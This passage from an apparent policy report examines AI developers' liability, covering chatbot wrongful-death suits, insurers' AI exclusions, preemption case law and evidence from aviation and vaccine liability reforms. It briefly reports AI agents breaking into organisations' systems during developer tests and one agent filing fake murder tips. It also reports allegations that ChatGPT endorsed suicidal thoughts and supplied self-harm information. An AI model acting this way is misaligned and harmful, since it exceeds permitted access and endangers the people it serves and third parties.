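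They will find causation harder to prove. The medical examiner attributed Wan's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also kill people who take their medicine. She had little of the drug in her blood, which supports her parents' account, but IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) points out that neither finding establishes OpenAI's legal responsibility. In suicide cases, a developer can argue that the person was already ill or would have acted anyway. Plaintiffs have one advantage over most people who sue over a drug or a pollutant, because the chat logs record exactly what the model wrote and when.

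Developers can also argue that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment protects. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from liability for what other people post. It is probably less useful to AI developers because they materially contribute to the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

### What courts had decided by December 2026

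The most important early ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after using a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the tort claims on First Amendment grounds, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that [LLM] output is speech". The free-speech group FIRE criticises her analysis as cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. She also kept Google and the chatbot company's two founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, which represented the mother, says it had sufficiently alleged that Google gave the company significant help and knew of the product's dangers.

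The judge ruled only that the case could continue. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no jury decided whether they were liable and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

The largest group of cases against OpenAI over harm to its own users is in San Francisco. The Superior Court there coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. Of the eight cases in the original request for coordination, five involve deaths and four rely partly on a California statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according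 to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). If a court finds that OpenAI violated the statute, that could help the plaintiffs prove negligence.

More suits followed in October, including three from Tech Justice Law (2026). As of 1 December, families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). In a federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, the judge refused in April to pause the suit while the state cases went ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on liability.

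The shooting cases were at an even earlier stage. On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI had asked the Florida court to dismiss the plaintiffs' revised claims. A judge scheduled a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's request to move the Tumbler Ridge litigation to British Columbia.

A verdict against social media companies gives some encouragement to plaintiffs suing AI developers. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in June 2026. The judge accepted that the platforms' design had caused harm regardless of their content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Meta expects to win on appeal. Design may also be harder to separate from content in a chatbot.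 A feature that keeps a child scrolling is separate from any one post, but in many of the chatbot cases the alleged harm came from the model's own words.

State governments can sue too. In October, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, and many of their claims resemble those that Meta had recently settled (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Consumer-protection laws often let a state seek penalties without proving that the company caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the private cases.

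Copyright lawsuits have cost more than any of these. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Copyright holders can claim damages that the law fixes for each work, without proving how much they lost. Developers therefore do face expensive liability where the law makes damages easy to establish. Copyright liability gives them a reason to be careful about training data, but not about cyberattacks.

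### Who could sue over the agent incidents

Several of the 2026 incidents involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Besides the break-ins during developers' tests, an agent submitted fake tips about unsolved murders, according to Hindustan Times. Proving a duty of care should be easier in these cases than in the shooting cases, because a developer running its own agent in a test can't blame a customer or a criminal for what the agent does.

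If an AI agent broke into an organisation's systems, the organisation could claim for the cost of investigating the break-in and repairing the damage, and for lost business. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims of hacking to sue, but it generally requires intentional access and rules out claims for negligently designed software. The organisation might therefore need to sue for negligence under state law, and many states restrict such claims when the only loss is financial. An insurer that paid for the victim's losses could usually take over the claim and sue the developer.

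People whose data an agent exposed could also sue, though in federal court they would have to show concrete harm, not just a risk of it. Someone accused of murder in a fake tip might have a defamation claim. The police would have more trouble recovering the cost of investigating the tip, since governments usually can't charge wrongdoers for ordinary public services.

Even a successful claim would cover only the damage that happened. If an agent breaks into a company and causes $1 million of loss, the developer owes roughly $1 million, even if the same fault might have let the agent shut down a hospital. Official permission to release a model would be a weak defence for these break-ins, because they happened during testing.

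A business that buys a model may itself suffer a loss, and its contract limits what it can recover. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. Under such a cap, a hospital that pays $2 million a year could recover at most $2 million, however large its loss. Developers make an exception for intellectual property, where they promise to cover customers' liability. Large customers often accept the cap because they have only a few developers to buy from. The cap doesn't bind people who haven't signed the contract, so a developer isn't protected from their claims if its model harms them.

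### What insurers will cover

Companies usually carry general liability insurance, which pays for injuries, damaged property and some other harms such as defamation. Older policies don't mention AI, so nobody can be sure whether they would pay for harm it causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk falls into this category, according to Hindustan Times.

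New standard wording that lets insurers remove this cover took effect in January 2026. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts policy forms that insurers across the United States use. Its form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, according to an article in the National Law Review. That phrase is broad enough to apply even when the AI is not the only cause of the loss. ISO's other new exclusions include CG 40 48 and, for policies that cover products and completed work, CG 35 08.

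AIG, Great American and WR Berkley also asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims, and WR Berkley wanted to exclude any claim that involves AI in any form, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. CSIS cites a report that state commissioners approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. Approval doesn't oblige insurers to use the exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose an AI exclusion, it will recommend that clients go elsewhere.

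These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. They could restrain developers indirectly, because a hospital or bank that can't insure an AI system may not buy it. But this is a crude check on developers, because customers lose cover even if they choose a safer model, so the exclusions don't reward developers for making their models safer.

Insurers can reward care through policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re sells up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models and, according to CSIS, has covered a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Beazley asks clients structured questions about how they govern AI before it will cover them. Such checks could influence a developer whose customers need insurance, but the market is still small, with typical limits of $25 million to $50 million for each client.

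The leading developers want far more cover than that. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it. An insurer liable for up to $300 million would bear at most 0.3 per cent of the loss from the $100 billion disaster in the worked example, so it would have little reason to spend heavily on preventing one.

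When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it warned prospective investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review. Companies have a legal incentive to disclose every risk they can think of, but the coverage insurers sell supports this warning.

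Anthropic could still pay for the harm from most accidents itself, and it has more to lose than the developer in the worked example. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reported that it had $131 billion on hand, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that investors were expected to value it at more than $1 trillion. But Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and a catastrophe might destroy much of its market value before victims could collect. For harms it could pay for, uncertainty about whether it would lose in court probably weakens deterrence more than any shortage of money.

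### Why claims from one model are hard to insure

Insurers can predict their total losses when their clients' accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects about 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the accidents are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than about $130 million, so it can charge a little over $10,000 a company and keep a modest reserve.

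Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and a single fault could affect them all at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would need enough capital to survive that year, and adding more clients who use the same model would increase the capital it needs.

According to The Decoder, Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said the insurance industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. CSIS compares this risk with terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents. Actual AI losses would be less uniform than in Kalinich's example, because companies use models for different tasks and some would catch the error. Insurers could also limit how many of their clients rely on one developer, but there are too few frontier developers to spread the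 risk very far.

### Whether courts and insurers could do more

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers pay punitive damages, on top of ordinary damages, when a smaller accident shows that they risked a catastrophe. Liability would then reflect harms too large for anyone to pay for or insure. Suppose a fault is 1,000 times more likely to cause a $10 million accident than a $1 trillion disaster. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each small accident would, on average, charge the developer for the disaster as well, and a rich developer could pay that amount.

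This would give developers a reason to prevent catastrophes, including those for which no court could make them pay in full. But somebody would have to estimate how likely the disaster was, and expert witnesses could disagree by a factor of a hundred. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are a hundred times the compensation. Under current law, a developer that has a near miss should expect to pay little more than the cost of the damage it did.

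Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability and insurance can restrain AI developers. They argue from the history of cyber insurance that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. In a reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) concedes that after some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by the insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the client less likely to lose in court, but also less likely to learn how to prevent the next attack.

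Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers can do better. Cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously and require precautions such as multi-factor authentication, and an AI insurer could test a live model fairly cheaply. He adds that even a crude premium based on how widely a company deploys its models would discourage reckless expansion. Such a premium would limit a developer's scale but would not reward it for making a model safer. Trout also considers compulsory cover for catastrophes if the industry fails to insure itself. The recent progress in cyber insurance is encouraging, but CSIS says that market took roughly 20 years to mature, and AI developers release new models every few months.

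CSIS attributes much of the problem to insurers often not knowing which models a client uses, what it uses them for or whether its claimed precautions exist. If insurers can't tell careful clients from careless ones, they have to charge both about the same, which gives careless clients more reason to buy. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents and licensed independent organisations to check companies' safeguards. Government review of models could also supply some of the missing information, but the classified review that the United States adopted in 2026 gives most insurers nothing they can use to set premiums.

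Better information would not be enough if developers had no liability to insure. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that a company that doesn't expect to pay for harm to others has no reason to insure against it, and that legally requiring it to buy a policy doesn't solve the problem. In the worked example, if the developer had immunity, the insurer would expect to pay no damages, so it would charge no premium however careless the developer was and would have no reason to inspect it.

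Weil and Arnold therefore warn against safe harbours, which promise companies reduced liability if they meet stated conditions. They see no such danger in the transparency and outside testing that a safe harbour might require, because both would help courts and insurers judge a developer's conduct. They also note that a developer can already cite its compliance with good practices in court as evidence of reasonable care.

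## When government approval blocks lawsuits

If a developer were sued over a model that officials had reviewed, it would cite the review in its defense. The usual American rule is that this helps the developer but doesn't decide the case. Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that judges often follow, a company that obeyed a regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken more precautions. Similarly, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be driving too fast. Courts are harsher on a company that breaks a safety regulation, and in many states the violation is enough to prove carelessness.

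Government approval blocks a lawsuit only if another legal rule gives it that effect. Most injury claims arise under state law, so Congress can displace them with a clause in a federal statute (express preemption). Without such a clause, a court may still find that a claim conflicts with federal law (implied preemption). A state legislature can make compliance a defence under its own law. Federal courts also protect contractors from some claims over equipment they built to the government's specifications.

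### Two devices from the same company

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* recounts that the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive introduced in 1970, was later linked to serious infections and several deaths, and thousands of lawsuits followed. Congress responded to such dangers with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which required FDA approval for the riskiest new devices. The act also bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Two patients later sued the manufacturer Medtronic, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether this clause blocked their suit.

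Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had never approved the pacemaker as safe. The Supreme Court explained that the agency could not review every existing device at once, so Congress had let older ones stay on the market and let manufacturers sell new ones that were "substantially equivalent" to them. The FDA had checked Lohr's pacemaker only for equivalence. That check took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 hours for a full approval. A dangerous device can pass it if the older device was dangerous too.

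In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let Lohr's claims proceed. The FDA had not required Medtronic to use the pacemaker's design, so a jury verdict that the design was defective would not add to any federal design requirement. The FDA did have rules on manufacturing and labelling, but five of the nine justices thought those rules were too general to block her other claims. A trade newsletter reported that five justices had also left open whether full approval would block a suit (The Gray Sheet's *Supreme Court Medtronic v. Lohr Ruling Leaves Possibility of Tort Claim Preemption* (1996)).

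The Court answered that question twelve years later in *Riegel*, a case about a Medtronic balloon catheter that had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The FDA had given the catheter full approval. The Court held that federal law imposed requirements on this particular device, because Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as the FDA had approved it and needed permission for any change that affected safety. The Court also held that Riegel's claims would impose different requirements, because a verdict that the design was defective would mean that state law had required another design.

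The Court therefore ruled against Riegel by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims that approval now blocks, including negligence in design, testing, manufacturing, labelling and marketing. Patients can still sue a company that broke the FDA's own requirements, because these suits, which lawyers call parallel claims, add no requirements beyond the FDA's.

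Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, argued that jurors see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, so they may demand too much safety. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress had passed the act to protect patients and probably had not meant to take away their right to sue. Scalia's argument is stronger for fully approved devices than for most products, since the FDA had weighed the catheter's benefits against its risks. His argument also applied to few devices at the time. In 2005 the FDA fully approved 32 devices and cleared 3,148 as equivalent to older ones.

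### A weedkiller's label

In June 2026 the Court extended this reasoning to pesticides. John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after using the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a warning. The pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

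Most lower courts had let such claims proceed, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court rejected them by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). The majority treated the approved label as a federal requirement because the manufacturer had to use it until the EPA agreed to a change. Justice Jackson, in dissent, pointed out that the same statute forbids selling a pesticide without the necessary warnings. In her view, Durnell's claim was a parallel claim because Missouri law required only what federal law already did.

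The majority also had to explain why the Court had allowed farmers to sue over a pesticide label in 2005. Those farmers complained that the product did not work as the label promised. When the EPA approves a label, it reviews safety but not effectiveness. Approval can therefore protect a manufacturer from claims about what the agency reviewed while still allowing other claims about the same label.

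Durnell pointed out that dangers can come to light after approval. The majority answered that manufacturers must report new evidence to the EPA, and that anyone can petition the agency to change a label. Both safeguards depend on the EPA acting. A manufacturer that reports a new danger no longer has to fear a lawsuit over the label while it waits for the agency.

### Brand-name and generic drugs

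The FDA reviews new prescription drugs at least as closely as high-risk devices, but Congress wrote no general clause blocking lawsuits over them. The plaintiff in Wyeth v. Levine (2009), Diana Levine, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug and some of it entered an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. Wyeth argued that it could not obey both the FDA and a jury that wanted a stronger warning.

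The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, because an FDA rule let a brand-name manufacturer strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth could win only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the change. The Court also gave no weight to the FDA's recent statement that approval blocked such lawsuits. It noted that the agency had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers knew more about their drugs than the agency did.

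Makers of generic drugs got the opposite result in PLIVA v. Mensing (2011). Two women had developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach medicine for years. Federal law required the generic's label to match the brand-name label, so the manufacturers could not strengthen the warning themselves. They could have asked the FDA to change both labels, but five justices held that federal law still blocked the women's claims. The majority acknowledged that this made little sense from the women's point of view, since they could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug.

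In Merck v. Albrecht (2019), patients whose thigh bones had broken sued Merck over the label of its brand-name osteoporosis drug Fosamax. Merck had proposed adding a warning about stress fractures, and the FDA had rejected it. The patients argued that Merck had described the risk badly and that the FDA would have accepted a better warning. The Court held that, to block such a suit, a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and that the FDA told it that it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides this, and only agency actions with the force of law count. A company therefore cannot block a suit by hiding evidence from the regulator or by obtaining an official's informal opinion.

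### Nuclear plants and airbags

Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee (1984) shows that damages claims can survive even extensive federal control. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at an Oklahoma plutonium plant, was found to be contaminated with plutonium in 1974 and died in a car crash days later. Her estate sued over the contamination, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The company argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, and the Supreme Court had held a year earlier that states could not.

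Five justices nevertheless held that federal law did not bar the punitive damages. Congress had long assumed that people injured by a nuclear accident could sue under state law, and it had given them no federal remedy. The justices admitted that it was inconsistent to stop a state from regulating a plant while letting a jury punish the plant's operator, but thought Congress had chosen to accept the inconsistency.

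The Court was less willing to let lawsuits proceed alongside federal regulation in Geier v. American Honda (2000), a suit over a 1987 car without a driver's airbag. The federal car-safety statute said expressly that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. Five justices blocked the suit anyway. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let manufacturers choose among airbags and other restraints so that each could come into use gradually, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan. A clause that preserves lawsuits therefore gives plaintiffs strong but incomplete protection.

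### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

In 1995 Michigan made drug companies immune from product-liability claims if the FDA had approved the drug as safe and effective, and if the drug and its label matched the approval when they left the company's control. Federal law did not require this protection. A company lost it if it had bribed an FDA official or intentionally withheld information that would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval. According to the Michigan Legislature's nonpartisan staff analysis, *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410* (2024), no other state offered drug manufacturers such a blanket defence.

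The immunity also blocked claims quite unlike ordinary injury suits. In 2011 an appeals court held that it barred a $20 million suit by Michigan's attorney general, who accused Merck of defrauding the Medicaid programme by misrepresenting the safety of the painkiller Vioxx. Courts later dismissed opioid claims by the state and by Monroe County. Michigan patients also missed out on a settlement of hundreds of millions of dollars for men who had grown breasts after taking the antipsychotic Risperdal.

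The exception for deceiving the FDA was hard to use because patients had to prove that a company acted intentionally. A federal appeals court narrowed it in 2004, ruling that patients could use it only if the federal government itself had found fraud. Another appeals court later disagreed.

Supporters of the immunity argued in 1995 that lawsuits discouraged research and raised insurance premiums. When the legislature considered repeal, defenders stressed the rigour of FDA review and proposed a presumption that approved drugs were safe, which a patient could try to rebut. The repeal took effect on 13 February 2024 and applies only to future injuries. It left in place a more general rebuttable presumption of non-liability and caps on some damages, according to Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision*.

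### When the government writes the specification

Boyle v. United Technologies (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the military's contract required it to open outwards. No statute protected the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court created a defence for it because a damages award would have penalised a design choice that was the government's to make.

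A contractor can use the defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers the contractor knew about. The defence generally fails if the government bought a standard product, or if the specifications did not cover the feature that caused the harm. The Court's example was an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer can meet that specification and still include whatever safety feature state law requires.

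The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) shows how narrow the defence remains. Fluor, a military contractor, employed an Afghan worker through a subcontractor at a base in Afghanistan. The military had interviewed and screened the man, learned that he had once been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. In 2016 he killed five people with a suicide bomb. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled in the attack, sued Fluor for supervising the man negligently.

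Lower courts dismissed the suit against Fluor because it arose from combat activities, but the Supreme Court revived it 6–3. The military had approved the worker, but it had not told Fluor to leave him unsupervised. The majority also held that federal law displaces state law only if the Constitution, a treaty or a valid statute provides a basis. It left a narrow exception for conflicts with "uniquely federal interests", such as the conflict in *Boyle*. Legal Planet's *An Encouraging Signal About Federal Preemption* (2026) inferred that the Trump administration would generally have to point to a specific statute to displace state climate laws. The same would apply to state AI laws.

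### Does closer review block more lawsuits?

The table compares the five decisions about federally reviewed products in which the Court gave a clear answer. The fourth column shows whether federal law let the company make the change the plaintiff wanted without asking permission first.

| Product | What officials reviewed | Clause displacing state requirements | Company free to make the change | Suit |
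|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohr's pacemaker | Equivalence to an older device | Yes | Only minor changes | Allowed |
| Riegel's catheter | Safety and effectiveness | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Roundup's label | Safety warnings | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Levine's brand-name drug | Safety and effectiveness | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Mensing's generic drug | Equivalence to a brand-name drug | No | No | Blocked |

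The device cases suggest that approval is more likely to block lawsuits when the regulator has reviewed the individual product closely. The same clause applied to both devices, and the main difference was how closely the FDA had reviewed them. The pesticide cases also support this, since the EPA's approval blocked claims about safety, which the agency had reviewed, but not about effectiveness.

The drug cases show that close review is neither necessary nor sufficient to block lawsuits. The FDA examined Levine's drug thoroughly, and she could still sue. A generic manufacturer mainly has to show that its product matches one already on the market, yet generic manufacturers had more protection from lawsuits. Federal law blocked the claims in Mensing because it forbade the manufacturers to change the label themselves. Close review therefore blocks lawsuits when a statute gives it that effect,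 or when it comes with a rule against changing the approved product.

The evidence better supports the view that a statute's wording matters more than the review. Before 2024, a patient in Michigan and a patient in Ohio could take the same FDA-approved pill, and only the one in Ohio could sue the brand-name manufacturer. The two Supreme Court decisions of 2026 also fit this view. Four justices (Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan and Barrett) were in both the majority that let Hencely sue, where no statute barred his claim, and the majority that blocked Durnell's claim two months later because a statute barred it.

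But wording alone is not a reliable guide. Most lower courts read the pesticide clause one way for years before the Supreme Court rejected that reading, and the clause in the car-safety statute did not save the suit against Honda. The device clause displaces state law only where there is a federal requirement, so its effect depends on the review. Lohr and Riegel came out differently because only the review in Riegel had created a requirement for the device itself.

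### The voluntary review of AI models

The executive order behind the 2026 review is not a statute and contains no preemption clause. Implied preemption is also unlikely, because a developer whose model has been through the review is still free to add safeguards or delay the release, and so can obey a state-law duty to do either. If a CAISI official told a developer that another safeguard was unnecessary, the advice would lack the force of law that Albrecht requires for preemption.

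The government did present its June export order against Anthropic as legally binding. If a customer sued over the nineteen days when it could not use Fable, Anthropic could argue that federal law barred it from giving foreign nationals access to the model and that it could not separate them from other users. The order would not give Anthropic a defense against someone the model had harmed while it was available.

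A developer might still argue that officials had made the decision for it. In June, officials approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. Suppose one of those customers used the model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sued OpenAI. Hencely suggests that official approval of the customer would not excuse OpenAI for failing to monitor that customer afterwards, just as the military's approval of the bomber did not excuse Fluor. OpenAI would have a better argument if the hospital challenged the decision to give the customer access. Even then, officials permitted that access but did not order it, and the defence in Boyle protects a contractor that did what the government directed.

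A direct order would help a developer more, but only if the government had authority to give it. In Hencely, the Supreme Court cited its 1804 decision holding a naval captain liable for seizing a Danish ship on orders that exceeded the president's statutory powers. A developer that obeys an informal demand from the White House takes a similar risk. The three dissenters in Hencely would have barred the suit because the Constitution gives war powers to the federal government alone. A developer could make a comparable argument about national security, but would have to persuade at least two more justices.

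Secrecy is a less obvious obstacle for plaintiffs. The government can keep evidence out of a trial if disclosing it would endanger national security, and courts sometimes dismiss a case that they cannot safely try without that evidence. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit on this ground, brought by five men who accused a Boeing subsidiary of helping the CIA transport prisoners for torture. The AI benchmark is classified, so a plaintiff who needed the results to show what a developer knew might never see them. Secrecy is much less likely to block a case about medical advice, where the chat logs and the company's own documents would usually be enough evidence.

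### What a formal approval would change

If Congress created a formal approval system with a clause like the one for medical devices, courts following Riegel and Durnell would probably block many claims about whatever officials had reviewed. Those claims could then no longer push developers to exceed the official standard, as lawsuits do in Shavell's model. But if officials had tested only for cyber capability, claims over an AI model's advice to a suicidal teenager should survive, much as claims about a pesticide's effectiveness did.

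Approval could also block lawsuits if Congress said nothing about them. Suppose the law required developers to sell each model exactly as approved until officials agreed to a change. If someone then found a way around a safeguard, a victim would struggle to argue that the developer should have fixed the safeguard the next day. Arguing that the developer should have withdrawn the model might not help either. In Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett (2013), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a generic manufacturer could have obeyed both federal and state law by stopping sales of its drug. Congress could avoid this problem by letting developers strengthen safeguards immediately and report the change afterwards, as the FDA lets brand-name manufacturers do with warnings.

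State laws could add to the legal protection that federal approval gives developers. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the product needed federal approval, the manufacturer followed the required procedures, and the agency approved the product after fully considering its risks and benefits. A plaintiff can rebut this presumption by showing that the approval procedures were inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information. The 2026 review would not trigger the presumption, because it is voluntary and does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks. A mandatory system that weighed them might trigger it from the first day, if courts treat a model as a product.

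A government-set specification would be more likely to block lawsuits if it was a deliberate compromise than if it was a minimum. If officials required a model to refuse certain kinds of request, a developer could comply and also refuse more, so a lawsuit over a missing safeguard would not conflict with the rule. If they instead decided that security researchers needed a model that answered some dangerous questions, a jury that held the developer liable for those answers would be overruling the government's choice. The developer could then rely on Geier, and on Boyle if the government had bought the model. Congress could reduce the risk that approval blocks lawsuits by stating that required safeguards are minimum standards and that damages claims survive approval, although the car-safety statute shows that courts may not always give such wording full effect.

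## What happened to safety when liability was reduced

Economists have tried to test whether products become more dangerous once people can no longer sue by studying natural experiments, in which a change in the law affects some products or firms and leaves similar ones alone. Accidents fell after Congress ended most lawsuits over older small aircraft, and vaccines did not clearly become less safe after a compensation fund largely replaced lawsuits. But some evidence from medical devices suggests that the threat of lawsuits makes products safer.

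### Small aircraft over 18 years old

Until 1994, an American pilot who crashed a small aircraft could sue the manufacturer even if the aircraft was decades old. That year, the General Aviation Revitalization Act ended most such claims for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were more than 18 years old. The average small aircraft was over 24 years old, so the Act immediately protected manufacturers from most such claims for most of the fleet.

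Helland and Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that accidents among these older aircraft then became less common. They attribute the decline to a reduction in moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of harm. Suppose a crash would cost an owner $500,000, of which the owner expects to recover $200,000 from the manufacturer. An inspection that costs $400 and lowers the chance of a crash by 1 in 1,000 saves the owner only $300 on average, so it isn't worth the money. If the owner can't sue, the same inspection saves $500 on average, which is more than it costs.

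A manufacturer that faces less liability might take less care, which would normally be hard to separate from the effect on owners. But the manufacturers had designed and sold these aircraft long before their liability was reduced, and could do little to change them. The study therefore isolates how owners and pilots responded.

In the 2008 working-paper version, Helland and Tabarrok used federal records from 1982 to 2003 for a sample of 20,000 aircraft. In a typical year, about 7 in 1,000 had an accident. After the act, that chance fell by about 11 per cent for older aircraft relative to younger ones, allowing for differences in age and model. A second comparison, of aircraft before and after they turned 18, used only the years after 1994 and gave almost the same result. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if the act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should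 if the real law was the cause. The published estimate was a fall of 13.6 per cent, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a Marginal Revolution blog post by Tabarrok.

The working paper also found that owners retired older aircraft sooner and flew them much less at night, when accidents are more often fatal. It measured precautions using accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, because the aircraft in them should resemble the whole fleet better than other crashed aircraft do. In that group, recent inspections, seat belts and flight plans all became more common after owners lost the right to sue.

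The evidence that the act saved lives is weaker. By the study's estimate, an 11 per cent fall would mean about 150 fewer accidents a year, and 58 fewer deaths if fatal accidents fell as much as the rest. But when the researchers separated accidents by severity, they found a fall only in minor ones, of nearly 100 per cent, which they considered too large to believe. A narrower comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 also pointed to fewer accidents, but the result was not statistically significant. Some of the overall fall may reflect less flying, since the study measured accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown.

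The study holds the manufacturer's care fixed, which is its main strength but also its main limitation on the question of crowding out. It can't show what happens when a manufacturer still making safety decisions stops fearing lawsuits. Aircraft manufacturers also remained liable for the first 18 years of each new aircraft's life, so they still had a reason to design it carefully.

### Vaccines and the compensation fund

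In the early 1980s, American parents began suing the makers of DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), over severe neurological illnesses. Congress feared that manufacturers would stop making vaccines, so in 1986 it passed a law creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began work in 1988.

The programme pays victims from a tax on each dose. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) describes how it worked at the time. A patient had to file a claim with the programme before suing the manufacturer. An official of the Court of Federal Claims decided whether the vaccine had caused the injury, but the programme presumed that it had for certain listed injuries that appeared within a set time. The patient didn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The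 programme paid up to $250,000 for a death or for pain and suffering, and patients could also recover medical costs and lost earnings. A patient who accepted the decision gave up the right to sue. One who rejected it could go to court, but could not use some common arguments, such as that the manufacturer had failed to warn patients.

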